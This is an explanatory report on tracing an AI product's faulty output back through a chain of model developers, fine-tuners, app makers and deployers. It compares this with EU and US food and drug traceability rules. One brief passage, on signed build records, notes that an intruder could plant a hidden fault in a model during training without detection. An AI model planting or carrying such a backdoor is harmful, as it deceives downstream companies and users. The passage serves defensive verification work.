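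Inserted errors have the advantage that the right answer is known. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Xi and colleagues, contains 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then adding one error. For natural failures, an answer is usually scored as correct if it agrees with an expert's reading of the log. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on earlier step accuracy by 3.5 and 4.4 points by tracing how errors spread. But their method uses a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without running the corrected task. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) runs the task repeatedly and looks for actions that vary between runs in ways that point to the failure.

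Better records help more than most of these refinements. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records of what each agent received and produced. Given only the outputs and no details of the system's setup, the paper's software found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full records and setup details, it reached 66% and 30%. Letting it rerun the task from suspicious points raised step accuracy only to 33%. These figures also assume that the software is given the correct answer to the task.

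The results are only partly encouraging for a chain of companies. The agents in these benchmarks are parts of one system with one log, while A, B, C and D each keep a separate log. Identifying the agent that made the mistake also doesn't identify the layer that caused it. If the agent that answers questions about doses made the mistake, the cause could still be A's weights, B's training or C's prompt.

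### When nobody can run the full test

Each company can fill in only part of the table. B has A's model and its own, so it can test both with a plain prompt, measure 0.5% for A's and 2% for its own, and conclude that its training added 1.5 points. C has B's model and can change its own prompt, so it can measure 2% with a plain prompt and 6% with its own, and conclude that its prompt added 4 points. Both results are correct, but they make C's contribution look much larger than B's. Neither company would discover the interaction, because that requires running C's prompt on A's original model. D can't replace any layer, so it can only count bad answers.

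The cause also becomes harder to trace once a model is withdrawn. Anthropic and Google have withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the models in the system prompt experiment, so nobody outside those companies can now repeat it exactly. C faces the same problem if a developer retires the version that gave the dangerous dose, because testing the replacement only shows how the new model behaves. Even with the right version, C needs a log of the retrieved leaflet and the settings to recreate the question.

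Even with full access, randomness limits what testing can show about a single answer. In the invented figures, B's training raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 6% when C's prompt is present. If the training never prevents a dangerous answer, five in six dangerous answers would not have occurred without it. By the same reasoning, four in six would not have occurred without C's prompt. The fractions add up to more than one because many answers needed both, but the test cannot establish whether this customer's answer was one of those.

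### Causing harm and being at fault

Even a perfect test would identify only causes, and a cause is not always to blame. Automated attribution methods already differ on which cause to hold responsible. Who&When looks for the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which the failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker. In the pharmacy example, the first rule might point to B's training and the second to the pharmacist who should have caught the dose.

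People disagree even more visibly when they have no fixed rule to apply. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs, with no guidance on which view to take. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. In one example, an expert who expected the agents to search the web first blamed a different step from one who thought that writing code first was acceptable. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single culprit understate how good models are at this task. That may be true, but the disagreement also means that a tool's answer depends partly on what someone thinks each agent should have done.

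The same is true of companies. Suppose B had warned C that short answers tend to leave out safety warnings, and C told the model to be brief anyway. The four rates in the table would then count heavily against C. The same rates would count against B if B had known this and not told C.

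## What records are needed to trace an output back through the chain?

To run a substitution test, an investigator needs C's log of the conversation and has to know which version of every layer was running when the customer asked her question. If the fault were in B's training data, someone would have to find the other products that use B's model, because their users could be in danger too.

Investigators need a run-time log to see how the chain produced a particular answer, and lineage records to see where a model came from. They can use the lineage records to follow a fault back to its source or forward to every product that inherited it.

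### The log of a single answer

An AI product's answers can get worse without causing software errors. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Its answers start to deteriorate during two weeks in which its operators rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. The system still responds quickly and reports no errors, so the usual monitoring looks normal. By the time enough users have complained for the operators to notice the problem, they may have made several more changes.

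Cesarano and Monperrus want companies to label every answer with identifiers for the model version, prompt, document index, filters and sampling settings that produced it. (Sampling settings control how the software picks each word, including how much it leaves to chance.) Operators could then compare answers from before and after a change to any of these. According to the paper, the software that companies commonly use to run models does not yet add these labels.

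A complete entry for the pharmacy's customer might look like the table below, which uses invented values. Her question passes from D's website through C's software to B's service, which adds B's system prompt. A runs the model on its servers.

| Field | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number and time | 70412, 3 November 2026, 14:07:31 | C, plus A and B if C sends it to them |
| Conversation | Her question and everything before it | C, plus any other company that keeps a copy |
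| Original model | A's model, version of 10 June 2026 | A |
| Fine-tuned model | B's medical model, version 4 | A and B |
| Form in which the model ran | Compressed to 8-bit numbers | A |
| B's system prompt | Version 7 | B |
| C's system prompt | Version 31 | C |
| Retrieved documents | Painkiller leaflet, 2019 edition, from the index of 28 October | C |
| Tools | Drug interaction checker, no result | C and the tool's supplier |
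| Filters | A's content filter: passed. C's high-dose filter: switched off by D | A for its own filter, C and D for the other |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, maximum 80 words | C, which chose them, and A, which applied them |
| Answer | The text she saw | C, plus any other company that keeps a copy |
| Human check | None | D |

An investigator could use this entry to find the old leaflet and the disabled filter within minutes. It would also list everything to freeze before replacing a layer.

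C could fill in more of the table than anyone else, because its software assembles the question and receives the answer. But C would not know that A had compressed the model by storing its weights as less precise numbers, which engineers often do to make a model faster and cheaper to run. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that compression can change a model's answers while its name stays the same. If C tested one form of the model and the customer used another, both logs could show the same model name.

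To put the entry together, the companies need a shared reference number. C could create one for each question and send it with the request, and B and A could store it with their records. Otherwise they would have to match their logs by time, which would be difficult for a developer that answers thousands of questions every second. Upstream logs can also identify the wrong party. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services so other software can use it, which can hide who is using the model.

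Identifiers are of little use if nobody keeps what they refer to. If C overwrites its system prompt with each edit, knowing that an output came from "version 31" doesn't let anyone recover the prompt's text. Programmers handle this problem with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every component in a program so that they can rebuild it later. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for AI products that would also record which components depend on each other. For example, a document index only works properly with the model that created it.

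C could make such a list for its own prompts, filters and documents, but it couldn't guarantee that A would keep offering the same version of its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no procedure for numbering and withdrawing versions.

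### What EU law requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Teichmann (2026) sets out the main duties in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, so that investigators can trace decisions and look into incidents.

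These duties would not necessarily produce all the records in the table above, even if the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk. For most systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks, but does not list the fields they must contain. The deployer's duty covers only the logs it controls, so D might keep six months of conversations and still have no record of B's system prompt or the form in which A ran the model.

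Keeping records for six months is probably long enough to trace an overdose, which someone would notice quickly, but it may be too short for a job applicant who learns a year later that software ranked her. The companies may also delete their parts of the record at different times. For instance, Amazon's 30-day limit for conversations with Claude Fable 5 could remove the model's side of the record five months before the deployer's.

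Developers of the most powerful models have separate duties to monitor their models and report serious incidents. Teichmann infers that to do this, they must collect their own usage data. Collecting this data is harder for a developer that cannot see its model's traffic.

### Why signed build records fit AI poorly

Software companies already have methods for recording where a program came from. In one of these, in-toto, whoever carries out a build step signs a statement about it. SLSA, a related framework, defines levels of assurance for such records. A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

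For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check the statement by rebuilding the program, since the same source code and tools should produce exactly the same file. To compare the two files, the outsider calculates a hash of each, a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the program.

This check fails for a trained model, because training the same model twice gives different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute this partly to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. During training, many processors work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, which can change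 the order in which their results are added. The resulting differences grow over millions of steps.

C can therefore use a hash to check that it received the file B published, but not to learn how B made it. An intruder who took over B's training computers could plant a hidden fault in the model, and B's systems would still sign the usual statement. Repeating the training would not expose the fraud, because an honest repeat would also produce a different hash.

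Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing the part of a model's production that nobody can check. Preparing the data, converting the model file and compressing the weights are often repeatable, so outsiders could verify those steps by repeating them. For training, secure hardware could certify which program ran, or a second training run could show whether the model falls within the expected range. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

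A model can also have several sources, and an investigator has to trace each of them. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, so a fault could come from the larger model or from the examples used in the training. A merged model combines the weights of several existing models, for instance by averaging them, and a fault could come from any of those models.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent this, because those frameworks are designed for products that have one parent and steps that anyone can repeat. The point about parents seems overstated, since ordinary programs also combine many components. The 48 open-source projects in the paper's own sample depend on 11,508 software packages. A research tool called AIBoMGen already uses in-toto statements to record the datasets and computing environment of a training run. The lack of repeatability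 is a more serious obstacle, and so is the lack of any agreement between companies about what each should record and who may see it.

The missing links matter most when a fault lies far upstream. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list those models automatically.

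### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of what a product contains. When a software component turns out to have a flaw, a company with good inventories can search them to find which of its products are affected. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets, licences and known limitations, in a machine-readable format. The two main standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI.

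Very little of this information is compulsory. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied CycloneDX-format inventories they produced with a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The four fields the tool treats as required are the format's name and version and the inventory's serial number and version. These fields identify the inventory and contain no information about the model.

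The tool gives each inventory a completeness score out of 100. The four required fields earn 20 points before any penalties, and the rest of the score depends on optional fields, such as the model's name, licence, training datasets, limitations and links to research papers. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include the parent model, so an inventory could score well without identifying it, even though an investigator needs that information first to trace a fault upstream.

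Even a complete inventory describes only one model. Tracing lineage would require B's inventory to link to A's, and C's to B's, in a way that software could follow and verify. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that current inventories are not linked in this way. Inventories also describe the model as its publisher released it, so an investigator could not learn from them which prompt or leaflet C used for a particular answer.

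Researchers have built tools that make these records harder to falsify. AIBoMGen creates and signs the inventory during training, so nobody has to fill it in from memory afterwards. Atlas records a model's history using secure hardware and a public log, and Laminator uses secure hardware to certify particular properties of a model. If B used such a tool, C wouldn't have to rely only on B's word. But these tools can't recover the history of a model that B has already trained without them.

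### How complete the records are on Hugging Face

Most public evidence about lineage comes from Hugging Face, because anyone can inspect the models there. Most of these models have a model card, a page where the publisher can describe the model, its uses and its origins.

Erfan and colleagues generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54, and none scored above 69. About 73% of the inventories included a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations and 10% contained a safety assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful and the rest were placeholders.

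Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 inventories contained an intended use or information about training, although publishers often describe both on their model cards. The tool more likely failed to extract this information than every publisher left it out. An investigator searching the inventories with software still wouldn't find it, but the solution would be to improve the tool rather than to make publishers disclose more.

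*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked at all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a base model, the model the publisher had started from, and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the other 70% had no base model to name because they were trained from scratch. Erfan and colleagues found a much higher figure for datasets, 39%, probably because they left out models that hardly anyone downloads.

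Jewitt and colleagues followed licences from dataset to model to application. They studied three popular licences that allow almost any use, as long as anyone who passes the work on includes the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the full text. Large organisations did no better than individuals. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice.

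Even when a model had both, applications that used it kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases, counting each pairing of a model and an application as one case. This is discouraging for lineage, because the notice is one of the few pieces of information about origin that companies are legally required to pass on. An application without the notice can sometimes still be traced. The researchers found these applications by searching their code for model names, but that only works when the code is public, and C's code would probably be private.

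*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build applications with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the application builders traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Those who tried found undocumented base models and information scattered across several sites. About 49% of publishers considered the base model's identity critical when choosing a model, compared with 25% of application builders.

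In the pharmacy case, C might check that its model came from B but never ask where B's model came from. The survey can't show how common this is, because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited application builders answered. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to reply, in which case the real figures would be lower.

### Working out a model's parent without a record

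If B had not named its base model, an investigator could try to infer it from other information on the site. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 models, mostly fine-tuned, after the field that names the base model had been removed from their cards. One method learned patterns from the recorded links between models, datasets and publishers, and used them to rank the possible base models. Its first choice was right in 44.2% of cases.

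A much simpler method, which guessed the first model named in the card's text, did better and was right in 54.2% of cases. So the test partly measured how well a method could find an answer that the publisher had written elsewhere. Both methods were wrong about half the time, and they would be of little help with a model whose publisher had written nothing. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode (2026) similarly criticises methods that rebuild family trees from the links that publishers declare, and argues that AI bills of materials will remain theoretical until someone can reliably recover the missing information.

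An investigator could also examine the model itself, an approach known as model fingerprinting. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so B's weights should be much closer to A's than to an unrelated model's. If the weights are secret, the investigator can ask both models the same unusual questions and check whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. Heavy retraining would make both kinds of similarity weaker. Comparing weights would not work after distillation, because the small model can have a completely different structure from the one it imitates, though their answers might still be similar.

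Such a test is more useful when there are fewer candidates. Suppose a test recognises 90% of a model's true descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If B admits to using one of ten well-known models but won't say which, the test has a good chance of identifying it. If A wants to find 1,000 descendants among two million models on Hugging Face, the test would find 900 of them but also flag about 20,000 unrelated models. A would then have to check almost 21,000 models by other means before warning anyone.

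Fingerprinting also can't show how a developer turned the parent model into the child model. It might show that B started from A's model, but not which textbook B used or whether a wrong dose in that textbook caused the overdose.

### What developers know about downstream use

To warn people about a fault, A would need to know who uses its model and for what. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose little about this. Developers scored an average of 25% on questions about usage data and 29% on questions about impact, such as which products use the model and how many people use those products. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Only seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs derived from, so the records of where models come from are incomplete too.

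The index measures what companies publish, which may be less than they know. But IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked important information because the deployers had it. Wan and colleagues gave credit to companies that admitted this and named the party they depended on. IBM and Writer had two of the highest scores for usage data, 80% and 100%, and may have scored so high partly because they stated clearly what information they lacked.

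Disclosure has improved somewhat since then. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers and found that the leading ones had made significant progress in sharing usage information. It also found that the public still could not tell how common harms and serious incidents were. Such statistics help governments and researchers understand how people use AI, but to find the pharmacy, A would need a list of B's customers and those customers' own customers.

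### Privacy, secrecy, cost and liability

The customer's question reveals which medicines she takes, and a complete log could store that information with several companies. Teichmann notes that the Act's logging duties raise data protection questions that AI and privacy regulators would have to resolve together. Partnership on AI replies that developers who host their own services can study how people use them without compromising privacy. This is persuasive for statistics, but it doesn't solve the problem for tracing, because an investigator needs to find one person's conversation.

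A better answer is to store the conversation separately from the identifiers. C could keep the text under strict access rules, while A and B kept only the reference number, the versions and a hash of the text. If C later produced the conversation, A could calculate its hash and confirm that C had not changed it. Someone could work out a short question from a plain hash by hashing millions of likely questions and looking for a match. C could prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

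Companies also have trade secrets. B may have spent years assembling its medical texts, and its licences may forbid it to say what they are. Cesarano and Monperrus propose limited signed statements, in which a company confirms a particular fact about a model's origins without revealing the rest. B might sign a statement that its model derives from A's version of 10 June and that its training data did not include a certain recalled textbook. C could check the signature and pass the statement on to D without seeing the data.

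C would still have to trust B, since a valid signature doesn't prove that a statement is true. An independent auditor could inspect B's data and sign as well, or secure hardware could certify which files were used in training. Limited statements also cover only the questions someone thought to ask in advance. If the wrong dose came from a leaflet nobody had suspected, B would have to check its own records.

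The identifiers are cheap to store. Ten 32-byte hashes take up 320 bytes per answer, so a chatbot that gave a million answers a day would need less than 60 gigabytes for six months, which fits on a cheap memory card. Full conversations take more space, but C would have to store each leaflet and system prompt only once. Keeping old models available for testing costs more, because someone has to maintain the software and hardware that run them. Smaller companies would also have to agree on common formats with suppliers that have little reason to adapt to them.

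The objection about liability is the hardest to answer. A detailed record can become evidence against the company that made it, especially if a court orders the company to hand it over. Cesarano and Monperrus accept that voluntary disclosure may leave a company more exposed to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are reluctant to report risks for the same reason, and suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

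Records can also clear a company. If C had logged the high-dose filter and D's instruction to switch it off, its defence would be much stronger than if it relied on its staff's memories. But a company can't know in advance whether its records will help or hurt it. If C keeps good logs and its competitors keep none, C may be the easiest one to sue. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that regulation or contracts will have to require companies to disclose certain facts. A common rule would remove the advantage of keeping no records, but it would also have to cover A and B, because C can't log what its suppliers don't tell it.

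## How do food and drug regulators trace a fault to its source?

Article 18 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires every food business in the EU to be able to name the businesses that supplied it and the businesses it supplied. People in the industry call this record-keeping rule "one step back, one step forward". Each business must also give this information to the authorities on request, and label or otherwise identify its products so that others can trace them.

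A bakery, for example, must know which mill sold it flour and which shops bought its bread. It doesn't have to know which farm grew the wheat. It also doesn't have to know who ate the bread, because the duty to identify customers covers only other businesses. Like the pharmacy in the earlier example, which knows its app maker but not the fine-tuner, the bakery may know only its direct supplier. But an investigator can trace a fault from the shop to the bakery, then to the mill and then to the farm.

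This works only if every business in the supply chain has kept its records and can find them. The general rule also doesn't require a business to record which incoming batch went into which outgoing one. If the bakery bought flour from three mills in a week, it could name all three without knowing whose flour was in a particular loaf. The investigator would then have to check all three mills, and each could have had several suppliers of its own. The EU has stricter rules for some products. For example, businesses must pass on a batch or lot reference with food of animal origin.

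Complete records of who sold what to whom can also contain a false description of the product. EUFIC's *Food traceability*, a guide from a European food information body, cites the scandal over horse meat in products sold as beef and argues that good tracing helps to identify the source of such a fraud. But tracing would not stop a supplier from falsely writing "beef" on the invoice.

### The American rule for high-risk foods

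The United States has had a similar one-step rule since 2002, but it left out farms and restaurants, the two ends of the supply chain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) explains why investigators found it inadequate. In its example, people fall ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery store, which have 15 direct and indirect suppliers between them. One restaurant bought from two distributors, one supplied directly by a grower and the other supplied by a different grower through a packer and then a repacker. Investigators have to trace all these routes to find that one grower supplied all three places.

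The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, reported to Congress that one-step records were not always enough to find such a common supplier. In trial investigations with more than 100 organisations, companies also used different terms and kept records differently.

Congress had already ordered a stricter rule in 2011, and the FDA published it in November 2022. The rule covers only foods on a list of those most likely to cause serious outbreaks, such as soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters, leafy greens, cucumbers and some seafood. It also covers products that contain a listed food in its original form, such as crackers filled with peanut butter. The FDA estimates that the rule will apply to more than 323,000 American businesses.

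The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires businesses to keep records at certain points in a food's journey, called critical tracking events. These include harvesting, cooling, first packing, shipping, receiving and transformation (processing, mixing or repacking the food). For each event, the rule lists the facts to record, such as the date, place and quantity, which it calls key data elements.

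A traceability lot code connects these records. The business that first packs the food assigns the code, and later businesses must pass it on unchanged unless they transform the food. A business that transforms the food assigns a new code and must record which lots it used.

The table below follows an invented lot of lettuce from a contaminated field to a shop.

| Event | Who records it | Lot code | Other facts recorded |
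|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting and cooling | Farm | None yet | Crop, field, dates, quantity |
| First packing | Packing house | Assigns P-118 | Farm, field, harvest date, packing date |
| Shipping and receiving | Packing house and salad factory | P-118 | Date, quantity, both addresses, where P-118 was assigned |
| Transformation | Salad factory | Assigns S-402 | S-402 contains lettuce from P-118 and P-121 |
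| Shipping and receiving | Salad factory and distributor | S-402 | Date, quantity, both addresses, where S-402 was assigned |
| Shipping and receiving | Distributor and shop | S-402 | Date, quantity, both addresses, where S-402 was assigned |

Suppose that several of the shop's customers fall ill. The shop's record contains the code S-402 and the place where it was assigned, so the FDA can go to the salad factory without waiting for the distributor. An FDA official said at a public meeting in June that this shortcut is the reason for recording both facts (FDA, 2026). The factory's records lead to P-118 and P-121. If people elsewhere also fell ill after eating salads that contained P-118 but not P-121, the main suspected source is the field where P-118 was grown. The farm must keep a map with the coordinates of each field, so inspectors know where to take samples.

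Regulators can also use the same records to trace a lot forward from its source. The packing house can list everyone who received P-118, and each factory can list the products it made from that lot. A recall can then cover those products instead of all the lettuce from the region.

Businesses must give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time that the FDA accepts. During an outbreak, most must also provide them as a sortable spreadsheet. But the rule doesn't require the shop to record who bought each bag, so officials still have to ask a sick person what she ate and where she got it.

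### A rule that nobody has to follow yet

Businesses originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In August 2025, the FDA proposed extending the deadline to 20 July 2028, and in November Congress barred it from spending money on enforcement before then. Congress also told the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" in how businesses track lots. The FDA discussed these at the June meeting and scheduled a second public meeting on lot-level tracing for 6 November 2026.

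Speakers in June broadly supported the rule's aims but raised practical problems such as mixed lots and broken shipping cases, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). For instance, a distributor that opens two cases with different codes to fill one small order would have to track both. The FDA also wants to require fewer businesses to comply. Before the November meeting, Beach (2026) reported in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the agency plans to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. The smallest businesses are already exempt.

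Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, argues in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* that the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes tracing faster, so flexibility about the code would leave businesses with the paperwork and none of the benefit. Marler thinks the outcome depends on whether Congress repeats its instruction in the next funding bill, due by 11 December.

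He probably overstates the point, since standard terms and a 24-hour deadline should also save time. But some concessions would do much more damage than others. The FDA estimates that the existing exemption covers 19% of shops and restaurants but only about 1% of their sales. Losing the code at a large distributor would be far worse, because investigators could no longer use it to trace food at any shop the distributor supplies.

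### How quickly and how often tracing works

The largest recent test of food tracing came in the summer of 2026, when lettuce spread Cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. The dates come from FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) and *Investigation Update* (2026) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency.

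The first illnesses began on 14 June. By 13 July, the CDC knew of more than 400 cases in four states. Michigan officials examined what 190 patients had eaten at the fast-food chain Taco Bell, and 90% of those interviewed remembered eating iceberg lettuce. By 16 July, the FDA had traced the lettuce at the affected restaurants to one supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which began a recall the next day.

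The recall came 33 days after the first known illness. More than 1,000 people were infected on the worst day before the recall, compared with an average of fewer than two a day in August. The final count was 12,883 confirmed cases, including 570 people who went to hospital and two who died. The CDC thinks the true number is higher, because many people recover without being tested.

Marler, whose firm represents many of the patients, writes that the traceback took weeks, largely because records between the packer and the restaurants probably lacked a matching lot code. The FDA's updates don't give the date the agency started tracing, so it is hard to tell how many of the 33 days a code would have saved. It could not have saved all of them, because people had to fall ill, see a doctor, get tested and answer questions about their meals before anyone suspected lettuce, and a case can take up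 to six weeks to reach the CDC. But with so many infections a day at the peak, saving even a few days could have prevented many of them.

Investigators often get less far than they did with the lettuce. Between 2024 and April 2026, the FDA investigated more than 50 outbreaks, in which at least 2,592 people fell ill. The Congressional Research Service found that in at least ten of these outbreaks, which sickened at least 300 people, nobody had identified the food. Better tracing records would help little in such cases until interviews or laboratory tests identified a food to trace.

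In other cases, regulators identify the contaminated food but can't find the farm it came from. *FDA Publishes Investigation Report on 2025 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Mangos* (2026) describes an outbreak with 56 reported cases. The FDA found one company that had imported or distributed the mangoes, but could not find the source because the supply chain was too complicated. It closed the investigation without a recall.

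Investigators can also find the source too late for a warning to help. According to the FDA's *CORE 2024 Annual Report*, the agency evaluated 72 incidents that year, began 26 full responses and issued ten public warnings. These numbers don't give a success rate, because one incident can run over several years. The FDA linked illnesses to a product in 20 responses but issued no warning in nine of them, typically because it had no useful advice to give, for example when the product was no longer on sale.

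One case in the same report took a decade to solve. The FDA investigated a series of Listeria infections in 2018 and again in 2021, and suspected soft cheeses such as queso fresco, but could not identify a brand. In January 2024, Hawaii's health department found Listeria in a cheese sample, and the bacteria were genetically related to those from a patient who fell ill in 2014. Further samples from the cheese maker's factory matched the outbreak strain, so laboratory testing gave investigators the link they had not found in 2018 or 2021.

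### Could companies produce the new records?

Between 9 March and 1 April 2026, the FDA asked 15 companies, including processors, distributors, shops and restaurants, to find the records of a particular product as if there had been an outbreak. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Traceability Rule Readiness Exercises Reveal Supply Chain Coordination Matters* (2026) reports that most replied within 24 hours.

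Many of the replies were incomplete or incorrect. About 80% of the companies had the lot code in at least some of their records, but only 40% had the correct code for every event they handled, and only 27% had complete information about where the code was assigned. With 15 companies, those last two figures would be six companies and four. All 15 had volunteered, so they were probably better prepared than most.

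The errors matter more when several companies handle the same food. If each of three companies had an independent 40% chance of recording the right code throughout, only about 6% of chains would have a complete set. The real figure is probably higher, because companies that work together are likely to succeed or fail together. The exercise supports this, since its best results came from companies that had agreed with their partners on what to record and share. Such agreement mattered more than whether they used radio tags or ordinary invoices. Customers' differing demands also caused problems, because suppliers often had to build a separate system for each large buyer.

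### A serial number on every box of medicine

American law requires more precise identification for medicines than for food. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, most packages of prescription medicine must carry a barcode with the product code, lot number, expiry date and a serial number unique to that package.

Thousands of packages can share a lot number, so a manufacturer can use it to recall everything from a faulty production run. Serial numbers can help expose counterfeits, because if two pharmacies hold boxes with the same serial number, at least one of the boxes is a copy.

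When a manufacturer sells medicine to a wholesaler, or a wholesaler sells it to a pharmacy, the seller must also send data identifying the product, the packages, the transaction date, the buyer and the seller. The seller also states, among other things, that it is authorised to trade and has not knowingly shipped an illegitimate product. Companies may deal only with authorised partners, such as licensed wholesalers and pharmacies. Each company keeps its own records, so a regulator investigating a package may have to collect data from several of them.

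If a pharmacist notices that the printing on a box looks wrong, the pharmacy must set the box aside and investigate. It can ask the manufacturer whether the serial number is genuine, and the manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer. If the medicine turns out to be counterfeit, stolen or otherwise illegitimate, the pharmacy must keep it away from patients and notify the FDA and any affected trading partners within 24 hours.

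As with food, drug tracing makes a concession to the businesses closest to the public, and small pharmacies don't yet have to take part in the electronic system. NCPA's *FDA surveying feasibility of DSCSA electronic tracking for small dispensers* (2026), a notice from an association of independent pharmacies, explains that companies with 25 or fewer full-time employees are exempt until 27 November 2027. The FDA is studying whether these companies can obtain the equipment, afford it and fit it into their work.

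The law also has gaps at both ends of the supply chain. It covers only finished medicines, so investigators can't use the serial number to find the factory that made the active ingredient and have to check the manufacturer's production records instead. Tracing stops at the pharmacy because dispensing a prescription to a patient does not count as a transaction. If the patient later has a bad reaction, regulators can connect it to a batch only if the report includes the batch number.

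Tracing a fault to a specific brand or batch matters most for biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibody treatments, which are made using living cells or organisms. Small changes in production can alter the medicine, so a problem may affect only one brand or batch. *Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Vermeer et al., 2013) examined side-effect reports from 2004 to 2010. For types of biological medicine with competing versions, about 96% of entries in the European database clearly identified the product. In the American database, only about 24% of entries for biological medicines suspected of causing a side effect included a batch number.

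The figures are old, and EU law has since required member states to ensure that such reports identify both the product and the batch. But the reason for the difference probably remains. A doctor can read the product's name in the patient's notes, while the batch number may be on a box that someone has thrown away. Without the batch number, a regulator may notice a problem with a brand but be unable to tell whether one faulty batch is responsible.

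### Finding the source, withdrawing the product and assigning blame

A company can withdraw a dangerous product before anyone knows where the fault began, and investigators can trace it without knowing who was careless. The EU regulation covers tracing in Article 18 and withdrawal and recall in Article 19, while Article 21 leaves liability for defective products to other law. Under Article 19, a business that has reason to believe it has sold unsafe food must begin to withdraw it, even if a supplier caused the problem, so a wholesaler who did nothing wrong has the same duty as the farmer who used dirty water.

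Regulators can also act on less evidence than they would need to explain the fault. In 2024, the FDA traced an E. coli outbreak to carrots from Grimmway Farms in California. Two samples contained dangerous E. coli, but neither matched the strain that had made people ill. Interviews and supply records still pointed to the carrots, and the company recalled them, which led to recalls by 20 brands. This was reasonable, because waiting for a match could have left contaminated carrots in people's kitchens, which would have been worse than wasting money on recalling safe ones.

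The lettuce outbreak shows more clearly how much can remain unknown after a recall. The supplier's parent company said the FDA had traced the problem to one independent farm, which accounted for under 1% of America's iceberg lettuce supply (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). The supplier still withdrew all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. Inspectors later found Cyclospora in a tank of outgoing wastewater at the processing plant and in one grower's drainage ditch. According to Outbreak Database's *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce* (2026), there was still not enough evidence to establish how the lettuce became contaminated. The parasite in the tank could have come from the plant, or the plant could have washed it off lettuce that arrived contaminated.

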